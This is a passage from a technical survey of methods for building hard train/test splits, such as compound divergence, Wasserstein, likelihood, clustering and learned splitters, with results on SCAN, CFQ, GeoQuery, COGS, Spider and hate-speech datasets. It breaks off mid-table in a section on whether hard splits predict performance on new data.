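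Keysers and colleagues set a to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. At 0.5, the formula treats training and test data alike and is sensitive to any difference in proportions, which suits atoms because their proportions are supposed to match. For compounds, whether one appears in the training data at all matters more than how often. An exponent of 0.1 has this effect because it turns a training share of 0.5 into 0.93 and 0.01 into 0.63, but leaves 0 at 0.

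To see the difference, suppose that 100 training pairs now include one ad and one bc, along with 49 each of ac and bd. The atoms are still balanced. With a = 0.1, the compound divergence falls from 1 to

1 − 2 × 0.01^0.1 × 0.5^0.9 = 0.32

because the model has now seen both of the test pairs. With a = 0.5 it would still be 0.86, and the test would look much more novel than it is.

This method needs a record of the rules that generated each example, unlike methods that use Wasserstein distances or clustering. The atoms are the individual rules, and the compounds are combinations of rules. An algorithm starts with empty training and test sets and adds one example at a time, choosing whichever keeps atom and compound divergence closest to their targets. Some of its choices are random, so it can produce many splits with the same divergences. A maximum compound divergence (MCD) split has the highest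 compound divergence that the algorithm can reach while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02.

### Results on CFQ

Keysers and colleagues applied the method to SCAN and to CFQ, a new dataset of 239,357 generated questions, mostly about films and the people and companies behind them. The model has to turn each question into a query for Freebase, a database of facts. The table gives the compound divergence of several kinds of split.

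| Split | CFQ | SCAN |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.047 |
| No output pattern in both training and test | 0.008 | 0.221 |
| Longer outputs in the test | 0.176 | 0.437 |
| MCD (range over three splits) | 0.694–0.713 | 0.734–0.736 |

The second row follows the same idea as the text-to-SQL query split, yet on CFQ it left the mix of compounds almost unchanged.

The next table gives the average accuracy of three networks, in percent.

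| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, MCD | SCAN, random | SCAN, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (a recurrent network) with attention | 97.4 | 14.9 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

On CFQ splits with intermediate compound divergence, accuracy fell as divergence rose. Compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy between splits, while the difference in length between training and test examples accounted for 11–22%. *-CFQ* (2020) reports the same relation for architectures designed for compositional generalisation.

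However, splits with equal divergence can differ in difficulty. The three CFQ splits had almost the same divergence, but the networks scored between 29% and 37% on the first and must have averaged less than 14% on the other two, since their averages over all three were below 20%. A tester should therefore build several MCD splits and report the score for each.

Kim and Linzen also object that such a split may not correspond to any principled linguistic difference. Scores on these more thorough tests are therefore harder to interpret. When a network fails SCAN's "jump" split, it is clear what the network was unable to do. Keysers and colleagues had to go through the wrong answers on one of their splits to find that the networks most often left out part of the question, such as the word "female".

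Keysers and colleagues also warn against tuning a model on development data with the same divergence as the test data, because the settings would then reflect the kind of new combination in the test. To learn how a model copes with unforeseen changes, they recommend tuning on a random split.

### Questions written by people

Generated questions lack much of the variety of human language. In *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020) adapted the method to questions that people had written. These questions come with no record of rules, so the researchers took the atoms and compounds from the database queries alone. In GeoQuery, a set of 880 questions about US geography, "longest" and "river" are atoms, and "longest(river)" is a compound. Every atom in the test must appear at least once in training. They call the result a target maximum compound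 divergence (TMCD) split.

The table gives results on GeoQuery for T5-Base, a pretrained model with 220 million parameters.

| GeoQuery split | Compound divergence | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.03 | 92.9 |
| Template (no query pattern in both parts) | 0.07 | 87.0 |
| Length | 0.17 | 39.1 |
| TMCD | 0.19 | 54.3 |

The "maximum" compound divergence here is only 0.19, compared with about 0.7 on CFQ, so splits with the same label can differ greatly in severity. The length split was harder than the TMCD split even though its divergence was slightly lower. T5 rarely produced answers much longer than the longest in its training data, and compound divergence does not measure differences in length.

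Success on SCAN did not carry over to GeoQuery. CGPS, a network designed for compositional tasks, scored higher than T5-Base on SCAN's length split (20.3% against 14.4%) but lower on GeoQuery's (9.3% against 39.1%). NQG, a parser that learns grammar rules from the training data, scored 100% on every SCAN split that Shaw and colleagues tried, but 41.1% on GeoQuery's TMCD split. It scored 1.3% on a random split of the text-to-SQL dataset Spider, because its type of grammar is poorly suited to SQL.

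### Do compositional splits agree?

Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) examined this problem more systematically in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*. They trained six modelling approaches on 18 splits of SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider, and measured the concurrence of each pair of splits, which is how similarly the two splits rank the approaches.

They compared the rankings from two splits using Kendall's tau, which here is the share of pairs of approaches ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means reversed rankings, and unrelated rankings give about 0 on average. Six approaches make 15 pairs, so reversing one pair lowers tau by 2/15, or about 0.13.

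The length splits make a good example, because all four datasets have one. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Approach | SCAN | COGS | GeoQuery | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one direction | 15.3 | 20.7 | 18.5 | 12.7 |
| LSTM, both directions | 11.8 | 24.9 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Transformer, not pretrained | 0.0 | 28.7 | 22.0 | 17.5 |
| T5, pretrained | 14.1 | 37.9 | 41.1 | 35.4 |
| BART, pretrained | 0.7 | 34.1 | 36.1 | 7.4 |
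| Neural-BTG, with a built-in grammar | 0.0 | 20.5 | 20.7 | 14.0 |

Seven pairs of approaches rank in the same order on the SCAN and GeoQuery length splits, seven rank in opposite orders, and one is tied on SCAN, so Kendall's tau is 0. The ranking on one split therefore doesn't help predict the ranking on the other. (Sun and colleagues report −0.09, probably because they compared individual training runs rather than averages.) Tau averaged 0.16 over all six pairings of the four datasets.

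The 18 splits in the main experiment form 153 pairs, and their mean concurrence was 0.22. Two splits would score about that if they ranked nine pairs of approaches in the same order and six in opposite orders. Only 10 of the 153 values were above 0.7, the threshold that Sun and colleagues set for high concurrence. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since retraining with a new random seed can change a ranking. When Sun and colleagues compared each split with itself over different seeds, the average was 0.76, about as high as two different splits could be expected to reach.

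Splits of the same dataset by different rules agreed more (average tau 0.38) than splits of different datasets by the same rule (0.32). This counts against one possible explanation for the disagreement between splits, that they test different abilities. If a model coped well with long answers but badly with new verbs, for example, splits that follow the same rule should agree across datasets.

The difference of 0.06 is small, and "the same rule" is a loose description, because SCAN's length split counts the actions in the answer, whereas Spider's measures the length of the question. Whether people had written the data made a larger difference. Average agreement was 0.54 for two splits of human-written data (GeoQuery and Spider), 0.22 for two splits of generated data, and 0.19 for one split of each kind.

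These results cast doubt on the idea that a compositional split measures a single ability called compositional generalisation. Some of the closest agreement was between an ordinary split and a compositional one. GeoQuery's standard split had a tau of 0.84 with Spider's template split, while Spider's own random split had a tau of only 0.35 with it. A good score on Spider's template split may therefore partly reflect general skill at writing queries. A researcher can still claim that one model handles new query patterns in Spider better than another, but needs results from several datasets to claim that it is better at combining familiar parts in general.

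### How much six approaches can show

Six approaches are a small sample for measuring agreement between rankings. If two splits ranked them at random, tau would exceed 0.7 about 2.8% of the time, because 20 of the 720 possible orders reverse at most two pairs. Chance could therefore produce about four high values in 153 comparisons, so any one of the ten high values is weak evidence that two splits agree. The average of 0.22 is more reliable, but every comparison uses the same six approaches, and a different six could change all the values.

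Very low scores add noise to the rankings. SCAN's three MCD splits come from the same data and the same algorithm, yet the concurrence between them is only 0.51 to 0.57. On the first split, three of the six approaches scored below 2%, so the order of those three is mostly luck. Sun and colleagues checked whether low scores explained low concurrence, and found almost no correlation between a pair's average score and its tau (0.026). Low scores are therefore an unlikely explanation overall, but they are hard to rule out for SCAN.

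Tau also depends on how much the models differ in strength. Nearly any split will rank a very strong model above a very weak one, so models of widely varying strength would probably produce higher concurrence than closely matched ones.

Pretraining complicates the comparison further. The word "hedgehog" may be almost new to a network trained only on COGS, but it almost certainly appeared many times in T5's pretraining data. Sun and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that replaced such words with made-up strings. On the COGS generalisation set, T5 fell from 82.9% to about 49% and BART from 78.6% to between 34% and 45%, while the Transformer without pretraining stayed at about 57% and scored higher than both. Scores on the in-distribution test hardly changed, so the strings themselves did not cause the drop. T5 and BART had apparently already learned, during pretraining, many of the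 word uses that COGS leaves out of its training data.

### Results with newer models

In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (May 2026), Fu and Liu compared two ways of training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on these datasets. Both are open models from 2024 and small by current standards. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce the correct answer one token at a time. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes eight answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes those that score above average more likely. Fu and Liu gave the models some supervised training first because GRPO on its own was unstable.

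The table gives accuracy in percent, with a GRPO score of 1 for an exactly correct answer and 0 for any other.

| Split | Llama, supervised | Llama, GRPO | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, turn left | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| SCAN, length | 11.9 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 22.7 |
| COGS, generalisation set | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| GeoQuery, template | 50.4 | 52.5 | 73.7 | 75.3 |
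| GeoQuery, length | 43.2 | 45.9 | 28.2 | 32.1 |
| CFQ, mean of three MCD splits | 81.1 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 80.5 |

GRPO scored one to seven points higher in every row. A version that gave partial credit for correct parts and structure made little further difference in most cases, though it raised Llama's score on SCAN's length split to 23.4%.

However, GRPO probably didn't teach the models to form combinations they couldn't form before. Fu and Liu also let Llama answer each question ten times and counted the question as solved if any answer was right. On SCAN's length split, the supervised version then solved 23.8%, and the two GRPO versions solved 23.8% and 24.4%. The supervised version could already produce almost as many correct answers, and GRPO mostly made the model more likely to give them on the first attempt.

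Progress since the first experiments has been uneven. On CFQ's MCD splits, accuracy has risen from under 20% to about 80%. On SCAN's length split, Fu and Liu's best result is 23.4%, barely above the 20.8% that Lake and Baroni's best recurrent network reached with a single layer of 50 units. The COGS scores of 81–84% are just under the 85.7% that a model could reach without closing any structural gaps, so it is unclear from them whether the new models have made any progress on those gaps.

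The choice of split still affects which model looks better. Qwen led Llama by 23 points on GeoQuery's template split but trailed by 15 on the length split.

Other methods have solved SCAN's length split, so the low scores on it reflect a limit of fine-tuning these small models on short commands. *Towards Compositionally Generalizable Semantic Parsing in Large Language Models* (Mannekote, 2024) describes least-to-most prompting, in which a model breaks a command into simpler ones and solves those in turn. With 14 worked examples, an older OpenAI model, code-davinci-002, reached at least 99% on every SCAN split. The same technique did less well on COGS and CFQ, whose sentences are harder to break up.

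Specialised systems also achieve near-perfect scores. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.59% on SCAN for a system trained on randomly generated grammars. The system received a specification of SCAN's grammar, so it did not have to discover the rules from examples. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that many near-perfect methods need either extra training data or drastic architecture changes that nobody has shown to work beyond these benchmarks.

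Contamination is also possible with prompting, because SCAN has been public for years and the web text used for pretraining may include commands that need more than 22 actions.

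## Computing a hard split from the data

Sometimes a tester has no date, source or grammar to split on. Forum posts have no agreed list of parts and combinations. Hate speech datasets often lack user names and sources, for privacy or because the builders didn't release them, as Züfle, Dankers and Titov point out in *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023). An algorithm can then compute a hard split from the texts themselves. It needs a measure of which texts are distant, improbable or difficult, and that measure determines what kind of novelty the test contains.

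### Distance between texts

The Wasserstein distance measures how far the values in one set would have to move to become the values in another. *BenchMake* (2025), a paper on turning scientific datasets into benchmarks, describes it as the "cost" of transforming one distribution into the other. For two equally large sets of numbers, the calculation is to sort both, pair them in order and average the differences:

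W = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Suppose six posts have lengths of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 words, and we put three in the training set and three in the test set. If the training lengths are 1, 2, 3 and the test lengths are 4, 5, 6, every length moves by 3, so W is 3. If the training lengths are 1, 3, 5 and the test lengths are 2, 4, 6, every length moves by 1, so W is 1. The first split is a much harder test of length. Compound divergence would be 1 for both splits, because it doesn't depend on how far apart two different lengths are.

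Real texts have many features, so the tester first converts each one into a list of numbers, such as word counts. Finding the split with the greatest distance is then NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it quickly for every large dataset. Søgaard and colleagues therefore use an approximation:

1. Index the distances between texts in a ball tree, which groups nearby items so that a program can look up neighbours quickly.
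2. Choose a random centre for the test set.
3. Put its k nearest neighbours in the test set, and use the rest for training and development.
4. Repeat with new centres and average the scores. They used five runs.

The distance between the training and test sets depends on which centre is chosen at random. With the six posts, a centre at length 1, 2, 5 or 6 gives the largest possible distance. A centre at 3 puts lengths 2, 3 and 4 in the test set and leaves 1, 5 and 6 for training, so the distance is only 1.67. A tester should therefore measure the distance for each split and report it with the score.

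Making the split requires no model training, so most of the computation goes into retraining the tested models on each split. ljvmiranda921's library *vs-split* (2022) offers the method for ordinary arrays and for texts processed with the software spaCy. By default, it puts 20% of the data in the test set. It represents texts without ready-made vectors by word counts, weighted by how distinctive each word is, and drops terms below a frequency threshold of 0.10. That threshold should be checked, because if it means a tenth of all posts, nearly every slur would be dropped before the distances between the abuse posts are computed.

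The features also determine what the split tests. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* maximised the distance between the distributions of morphemes, the meaningful parts of words, so its test words contained unfamiliar parts. Using raw word counts may come close to splitting by length, because long posts have higher counts.

How much harder the test becomes depends on the data. Liu and Prud'hommeaux made five Wasserstein splits of each of their word-segmentation datasets. Average F1 was 17.85 points lower than on random splits for Zulu but only 6.75 lower for Russian, and scores varied more from split to split. (They doubt that the two kinds of average are directly comparable, and how well either forecasts scores on new data is a separate dispute.)

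Label imbalance is a common failure because none of the four steps controls the labels. If the random centre is an abusive post, most of its neighbours may be abusive too. The score then reflects a change in the share of abusive posts as well as any change in wording.

### Improbable texts

Godbole and Jia (2022), in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, wanted to know whether models that learn from common sentences can handle rare ones. They scored each text with GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that estimates the probability of each token from those before it:

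s(x) = Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

The tester puts the texts with the lowest scores in the evaluation set and uses the rest for training. GPT-2 can score the texts as it is, with a short prompt describing the task, or after fine-tuning on the dataset. For the fine-tuned version, Godbole and Jia divided the data into three folds and scored each fold with a copy fine-tuned on the other two, so that no copy scored its own training examples. For tasks with two texts, such as a passage and a question, they scored the second text given the first.

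Every extra token lowers s, so the plain method puts long texts in the test set. To control for this, Godbole and Jia grouped texts of equal length and took the lowest-scoring share of each group. Dividing s by length instead overcorrected and filled the test set with short texts. For tasks with fixed labels, they also split the texts under each label separately to keep the label proportions the same.

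They tested the method on three datasets. Spider contains text-to-SQL questions; SNLI contains sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither; and BoolQ contains yes/no questions about passages. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Split | Spider, T5-base | SNLI, ELECTRA-large | SNLI, people | BoolQ, ELECTRA-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.6 | 91.0 | 88.7 | 85.5 |
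| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 66.0 | 82.6 | 83.6 | 82.6 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, length controlled | 71.3 | 81.6 | 84.4 | 82.1 |
| Prompted GPT-2 | 60.6 | 85.9 | 85.2 | 83.7 |
| Prompted GPT-2, length controlled | 73.5 | 84.9 | 86.4 | 81.9 |

The gap on BoolQ was small. Accuracy fell by 1.8 to 5.5 points across four models and all versions of the split, and the margin of error on a single score is about 1.5 points with 2,540 test questions. The 33% rise in BoolQ errors that Godbole and Jia report in their summary corresponds to a fall in RoBERTa-large's accuracy from 84.4% to 79.3%. They acknowledge that the method may not make a new dataset much harder.

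Length explains part of the difficulty on Spider, where controlling for it recovered 5.3 of the 12.6 lost points with the fine-tuned scorer. It doesn't explain the difficulty on SNLI or BoolQ, where the length-controlled splits were slightly harder. A plain length split of Spider was harder than any of these, with T5-base at 50.0%, so a tester who expects longer questions can build the test without a language model.

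The choice of scoring model matters a little. Replacing the medium-sized GPT-2 with the large one changed 16% of Spider's evaluation examples in the fine-tuned version and lowered T5-base's score by another 4.2 points. Scoring takes only one pass through the data, plus a few short training runs if the tester fine-tunes the scorer.

Godbole and Jia divided the improbable texts at random into development and test data, so they chose model settings using the same kind of text that they tested on. Keysers and colleagues advise against this, but Godbole and Jia argue that a model tuned only on ordinary data can look worse at generalising than it is. Testers should say which kind of development data they used.

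A text can also be improbable for uninteresting reasons. Among RoBERTa-large's errors on the hardest SNLI split, Godbole and Jia found examples that required knowledge of terms such as "crowd-surfing", but also misspellings and a small share of wrong or ambiguous labels. In the abuse dataset, a low-scoring text might be a useful test item, such as one containing a slur that a user deliberately misspelled to avoid the filter, but it might equally be a pasted error message.

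### Clusters in a classifier's representations

Züfle and colleagues looked for posts that a trained classifier represents similarly, whether or not a person would consider them similar. They fine-tuned a language model to detect hate speech, then recorded the vector its final layer uses to classify each post. They grouped nearby vectors into clusters with the k-means algorithm. They then assigned each whole cluster to either the training set or the test set, with 10% of the data in the test set and the same mix of labels in both.

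They chose the test clusters in two ways. The first, Subset-Sum-Split, selects clusters whose label counts add up to the target. If the test needs 200 abusive and 800 harmless posts, a cluster with 120 abusive and 500 harmless posts can be combined with one that has 80 and 300. The clusters need not be near each other. When no combination fits exactly, random posts from another cluster fill the gap.

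The second, Closest-Split, holds out a single region. It starts from the cluster farthest from all the others, adds its nearest neighbours while there is room, and fills any remaining places with individual posts close to the chosen clusters. Both methods try every number of clusters from 3 to 50. Closest-Split keeps the number that requires the fewest individual posts, so that the clusters stay as whole as possible.

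The experiment used two datasets. One contains 22,317 Reddit posts, 23.5% of them labelled as hate. The other, HateXplain, contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab labelled hateful, offensive or normal. The models were BERT in two sizes, RoBERTa, and HateBERT, which had extra pretraining on abusive Reddit posts.

On random splits of the Reddit data, all four models had an F1 of about 82 for the hate class. On Closest-Split, it was mostly between 0 and 25. A model with an F1 of 0 correctly identified none of the hateful posts, though labelling every post harmless would still give an accuracy of about 76%. On HateXplain, F1 averaged over the three labels was between 60 and 66 on random splits and fell by around 36 points on Closest-Split, to the level of guessing or below. Subset-Sum-Split also lowered scores, but the size of the drop varied widely with the random starting point of the clustering.

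Züfle and colleagues then tried to find out what made Closest-Split hard. The table gives the correlation between each property of a split and the drop in F1. An asterisk marks correlations that were significant at the 5% level.

| Property of the split | Reddit | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap between training and test | 0.24 | −0.51* |
| Length of test posts | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Rare words in the test | 0.13 | 0.44* |
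| Categories of hate keyword under-represented in training | 0.47* | 0.32* |
| Targeted groups under-represented in training | – | 0.21 |
| Difference in source (Twitter or Gab) | – | 0.05 |

Züfle and colleagues conclude that no surface property clearly explains the difficulty on both datasets. Missing keyword categories come closest, but their correlations with difficulty, 0.47 and 0.32, account for only 22% and 10% of the variation, though both are significant. An engineer whose model fails on Closest-Split therefore learns that it has a weakness, but not what to fix. Reading a sample of the held-out posts may help, though Züfle and colleagues found no clear pattern when they looked through the clusters' topics by hand.

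Building the split takes one fine-tuning run and some clustering, and other models can then use the same split. Fine-tuning is necessary because clusters from models that had only been pretrained did not produce splits as hard.

Anyone who rebuilds the split should save the exact list of test posts. splytters' *API reference*, the documentation of a Python library that includes both methods, says that the test sets from two random seeds can range from nearly identical to almost completely different. It also says that the paper and its released code differ in the final step. In the paper, the remaining places go to the posts nearest to the centre of any chosen cluster, while in the code they go to the posts nearest to the average of all the posts already in the test set.

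### A splitter trained against a predictor

*Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (Bao and Barzilay, 2022) replaces the fixed measure with a model, the splitter, that learns whether to put each example in the training set or the test set. The splitter is trained against a second model, the predictor, which learns the task.

The first split is random. A predictor trains on two thirds of the training part, with the remaining third used to decide when to stop, and then answers the test items. From the results, the splitter learns to move items the predictor got right into training and keep items it got wrong in the test. The splitter then divides the whole dataset again, and a new predictor trains from scratch. The gap between training and test performance usually stops growing within 50 rounds.

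There are two easy ways to make a predictor fail, by giving it almost no training data or by giving it only one label. The splitter's objective penalises both:

L = L_gap + Ω₁ + Ω₂

L_gap is low when the splitter moves correctly answered test items to the training set and keeps the others in the test set. Ω₁ grows as the training share moves away from 75%, and Ω₂ grows as the mix of labels in either part moves away from that of the full dataset. Collecting one predictor's errors would satisfy neither constraint, and it would miss unusual examples that happened to be in the training part.

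Bao and Barzilay tried this on 206,175 sentence pairs from MNLI, which has the same three labels as SNLI. BERT scored 79.4% on a random split and 27.8% on the learned one, below the roughly one third expected from guessing. Most pairs with negation words such as "never" were contradictions in the training part of the learned split, but most were not in the test part. A model that relied on negation words would therefore do worse on the test part than guessing. Researchers had already identified this shortcut in MNLI, but the splitter was given no information about it.

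This method takes the most computation of the four because it trains up to 50 predictors. It typically fails by collecting mislabelled examples in the test set, since a good predictor gets those "wrong" every time. Bao and Barzilay measured this by corrupting 10% or 20% of the labels in a set of handwritten digits, and more than 99% of the mislabelled digits ended up in the test set. Such a split is useful for cleaning a dataset but would make a bad benchmark, because the best possible model would score lowest. A tester should read a sample of the test items before training anything else on the split.

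The splitter also can't hold out examples that were never collected. If no post in the dataset uses a slur in a friendly way, no split will show how the classifier treats such posts.

### Five splits of the same objects

The comparison in *Not All Splits Are Equal* (Fircă, Bărbălau and colleagues, September 2025) shows what a tester loses by removing more of the overlap between training and test data, although its models process images. The paper tests whether a simple classifier can learn an attribute such as "has four legs" from some objects and recognise it in others. A model trained on dogs and tested on cats may succeed by recognising mammals, which wouldn't work if it were tested on chairs.

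They used 1,854 objects and 211 attributes, and divided the objects in five ways:

- at random
- by asking ChatGPT-4o for pairs of similar objects, such as "cup" and "mug", and keeping these in training
- by putting the objects with the closest neighbours in training
- by clustering the objects' image features and keeping each cluster on one side
- by keeping each of 53 human-made categories, such as "container", on one side

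The table gives F1 minus the F1 expected from guessing, for classifiers built on the features of four image models. The last column measures leakage as the correlation, across attributes, between a classifier's score and the extent to which the objects with that attribute belong to a single category. A high value suggests that the classifier is recognising categories.

| Split | SigLIP | CLIP | Swin-V2 | DINOv3 | Leakage |
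|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.0 | 43.6 | 43.2 | 40.0 | 0.37 |
| ChatGPT pairs | 43.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 38.2 | 0.36 |
| Similarity | 42.8 | 40.9 | 39.2 | 36.9 | 0.36 |
| Clusters | 39.9 | 38.6 | 34.3 | 34.3 | 0.12 |
| Categories | 32.1 | 33.2 | 25.1 | 27.1 | 0.06 |

The ChatGPT pairs and the similarity method barely reduced leakage, because they left most objects ungrouped. The pairs covered only 12% of the objects. Clustering removed most of the leakage and lowered scores by 5 to 9 points, while the human categories removed slightly more and lowered scores by 10 to 18 points.

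Fircă and colleagues prefer clustering as the best compromise. Their evidence is a little generous to it, since they chose 100 clusters because that number gave the highest scores. The correlation stayed at or below about 0.3 for every number they tried, so the reduction in leakage doesn't depend entirely on that choice, but it could be much smaller with another number. A higher score is also a questionable reason to prefer a test. If the goal is to find out whether a model can transfer "has four legs" from dogs to chairs, the category split tests this more directly, and its lower scores may simply mean that the model does it poorly.

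The ranking changed too. Swin-V2 was three points ahead of DINOv3 on the random split, level with it on the clusters and two points behind on the categories. Swin-V2 probably relied more on categories than the other models did, because it lost the most on the category split, which people had defined without using the model. Its large drop on the clusters is therefore probably not just a result of Fircă and colleagues building them from its features.

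### Is the failure built in?

An algorithm that searches for a split on which models do badly will usually find one, so a low score on that split isn't surprising. This objection applies most strongly to Learning to Split, where the predictor's errors directly influence which examples go into the test set. The reason for the low score matters, because some possible reasons have nothing to do with generalisation.

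The training part might have become too poor to learn the task from. Züfle and colleagues had set aside 10% of HateXplain before making any splits. Models trained on the Closest-Split training data did about as well on these posts as models trained on random data, so they had learned to classify typical posts. (The researchers had also used the same posts to tune the models that supplied the clusters, so the check was not completely independent.)

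A split might also be hard only because it exploits one model's quirks. Züfle and colleagues trained each of their four models on splits built from the others, and the scores stayed low, though each model did slightly worse on its own split. Godbole and Jia used GPT-2 to choose the test questions for Spider, then had it perform the task. It trailed T5-base by 9.3 points on the random split and by 8.1 to 11.6 points on the likelihood splits, so using GPT-2 to choose the questions did not consistently put it at a further disadvantage. These results are fairly good evidence that the difficulty does not depend mainly on one model's quirks, at least among models as similar as these.

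The held-out items might be difficult or mislabelled wherever they were placed, which is harder to rule out. On the likelihood split of SNLI, ELECTRA-large lost 8.4 points and people lost 5.1, so more than half of the model's loss may come from items that are harder or more ambiguous for everyone. With length controlled, the model lost 9.4 points and people lost 4.3.

Godbole and Jia also reversed the split, training on improbable texts and testing on probable ones. ELECTRA-large then scored 96.7% on SNLI, compared with 91.0% on the random split, so separating the data by likelihood doesn't always lower scores. Models may need to train on improbable texts before they can handle them, or probable texts may just be easy. The result fits both explanations equally well.

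A calculation on Spider comes closer to separating the two. Spider's queries are graded from easy to extra hard, and the development data of one likelihood split contained more of the hard ones. If T5-base had kept its random-split accuracy at every grade, this change would have lowered its score from 80.6% to 77.2%. It scored 64.8%, so the larger share of hard queries accounts for only 3.4 of the 15.8 points lost. But questions within a grade can also differ in difficulty.

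The hate speech splits lack such a check and may need one. When Züfle and colleagues plotted one Closest-Split of HateXplain, the test posts lay in a mixed area between the regions for normal and hateful posts. Human annotators may have found posts near such a boundary the hardest to label.

A direct control would be to score the same posts twice. The tester also runs ordinary cross-validation on the full dataset, so that a model trained on a random sample of the other posts predicts each one, and then measures accuracy on the posts in the hard test. If that accuracy is 80% but falls to 40% when the whole region is missing from training, the missing data caused the drop. If it is only 45% even in cross-validation, the posts are hard regardless. This takes only five or ten more training runs, and Nie and colleagues used the same principle when they compared code splits on shared test items.

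Bao and Barzilay also tested whether their split is informative by using it to group MNLI training examples. They trained a new model to do as well as possible on the worst of these groups, then measured its accuracy on groups that people had defined by label and the presence of negation words. Accuracy on the worst of the human-defined groups rose from 60.4% to 72.1%, while average accuracy fell from 81.9% to 78.7%. A split of pure noise would probably not help with a weakness that people had identified separately.

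Züfle and colleagues warn that their splits probably underestimate performance in real use, just as standard and random splits often overestimate it, so the scores are not forecasts. They recommend the splits for research on robustness. For the website, an F1 of 20 on Closest-Split would be a reason to look for a blind spot, but it would not mean that next year's filter will miss most of the abuse.

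### Which models these results cover

The language models in these experiments are old and small. Søgaard and colleagues used BERT and several simpler networks in 2020. Godbole and Jia tested T5, GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, Bao and Barzilay used BERT and a small convolutional network for text, and the 2023 hate speech experiment used only BERT and its close relatives. Newer models have trained on far more text, so a region missing from the fine-tuning data may be less of a gap for them, but nobody appears to have measured this or published a rerun of the hate speech experiment on them.

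The splitting methods are still in use. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025), which adapts language models to individual users, clusters users to build its out-of-distribution test set. It ranks each cluster by its distance from the others divided by one plus its size, so small, isolated clusters enter the test set first. This ensures that the test users are unusual, but in a dataset of forum posts it might mainly select spam accounts.

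A newer result gives a reason not to rely on any single hard split. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) scored models from two open families, OLMo2 and OPT, on several out-of-distribution test sets throughout fine-tuning. After controlling for in-distribution performance, they checked whether gains on one test set correlated with gains on another. Some pairs correlated positively and others negatively, and the direction depended on the model. A version of the abuse classifier that does unusually well on a held-out cluster could therefore do unusually badly on improbable posts, and the tester would have to build both splits to find out.

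## Whether harder splits predict performance on new data

Suppose a website's abuse classifier scores 90% on a random split and 60% on an adversarial one. The website's owner wants to know which score is closer to the one the classifier will get on next year's posts. A tester can answer this for a given task by scoring a model on several kinds of split and on a new sample of labelled data, then checking which split's score is closest to the score on the new sample.

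### Seven tasks and their new samples

Søgaard and colleagues ran this experiment to argue against the random splits that Gorman and Bedrick had recommended. They compared predefined splits (where they existed), random splits, length splits with the longest tenth of sentences as the test set, and adversarial splits based on Wasserstein distance.

Two of the seven tasks are probes, which train a simple classifier on BERT's sentence representations to find out what information they contain. One probe is a word classification task, and the other involves detecting whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. The remaining tasks are tagging parts of speech, writing headlines, predicting emojis, classifying news, and estimating how much editing a machine translation needs.

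Guessing is easier on some test sets than on others, so the researchers reported error reductions:

r = (p_s − p_b) / (1 − p_b)

Here p_s is the system's score and p_b is the score of a baseline that guesses at random or, for headlines, copies the input sentence. If guessing gets half the answers right, an error reduction of 0.80 means 90% accuracy, and 0.45 means 72.5%.

The table gives error reductions for every task except translation quality. The translation quality row gives the size of the error, so higher numbers are worse.

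| Task | Source of the new sample | Predefined | Random | Length | Adversarial | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | Xinhua news, after training on the *Wall Street Journal* | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Word classification (BERT) | Project Gutenberg, after training on the Toronto Book Corpus | 0.520 | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Swapped words (BERT) | as above | 0.800 | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
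| Headline writing | late 2004, after training on earlier years | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Emoji prediction | tweets from one later day | – | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| News classification | the last year of the collection | – | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Translation quality (error) | a second, unofficial test set | 0.502 | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |

Random splits overestimated performance on new samples for all seven tasks. The overestimate was largest on the swapped-word task, where BERT removed 81% of the baseline's error on random splits but only 45% on the new samples. Length splits overestimated performance on five tasks and adversarial splits on four, although both were meant to be hard.

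Søgaard and colleagues report that the mean squared difference between each split's score and the new sample's score was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for length splits and 0.011 for adversarial splits. They recommend collecting several independent test sets or, if that is impossible, using several biased splits.

### What the averages depend on

On the five tasks with a predefined split, predefined and random splits did about equally badly, with mean squared differences of 0.050 and 0.042. The summary figure of 0.179 for predefined splits would make them six times worse than random splits, but it is the mean absolute difference for those five tasks, not the mean squared difference. The adversarial rows give 0.013 instead of 0.011, which barely changes the result.

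A bigger problem is that the two BERT tasks account for 88% of the random splits' squared error. The next table shows the mean squared differences without those tasks, and then also without translation quality, which is on a different scale from the other rows.

| Tasks included | Random | Length | Adversarial |
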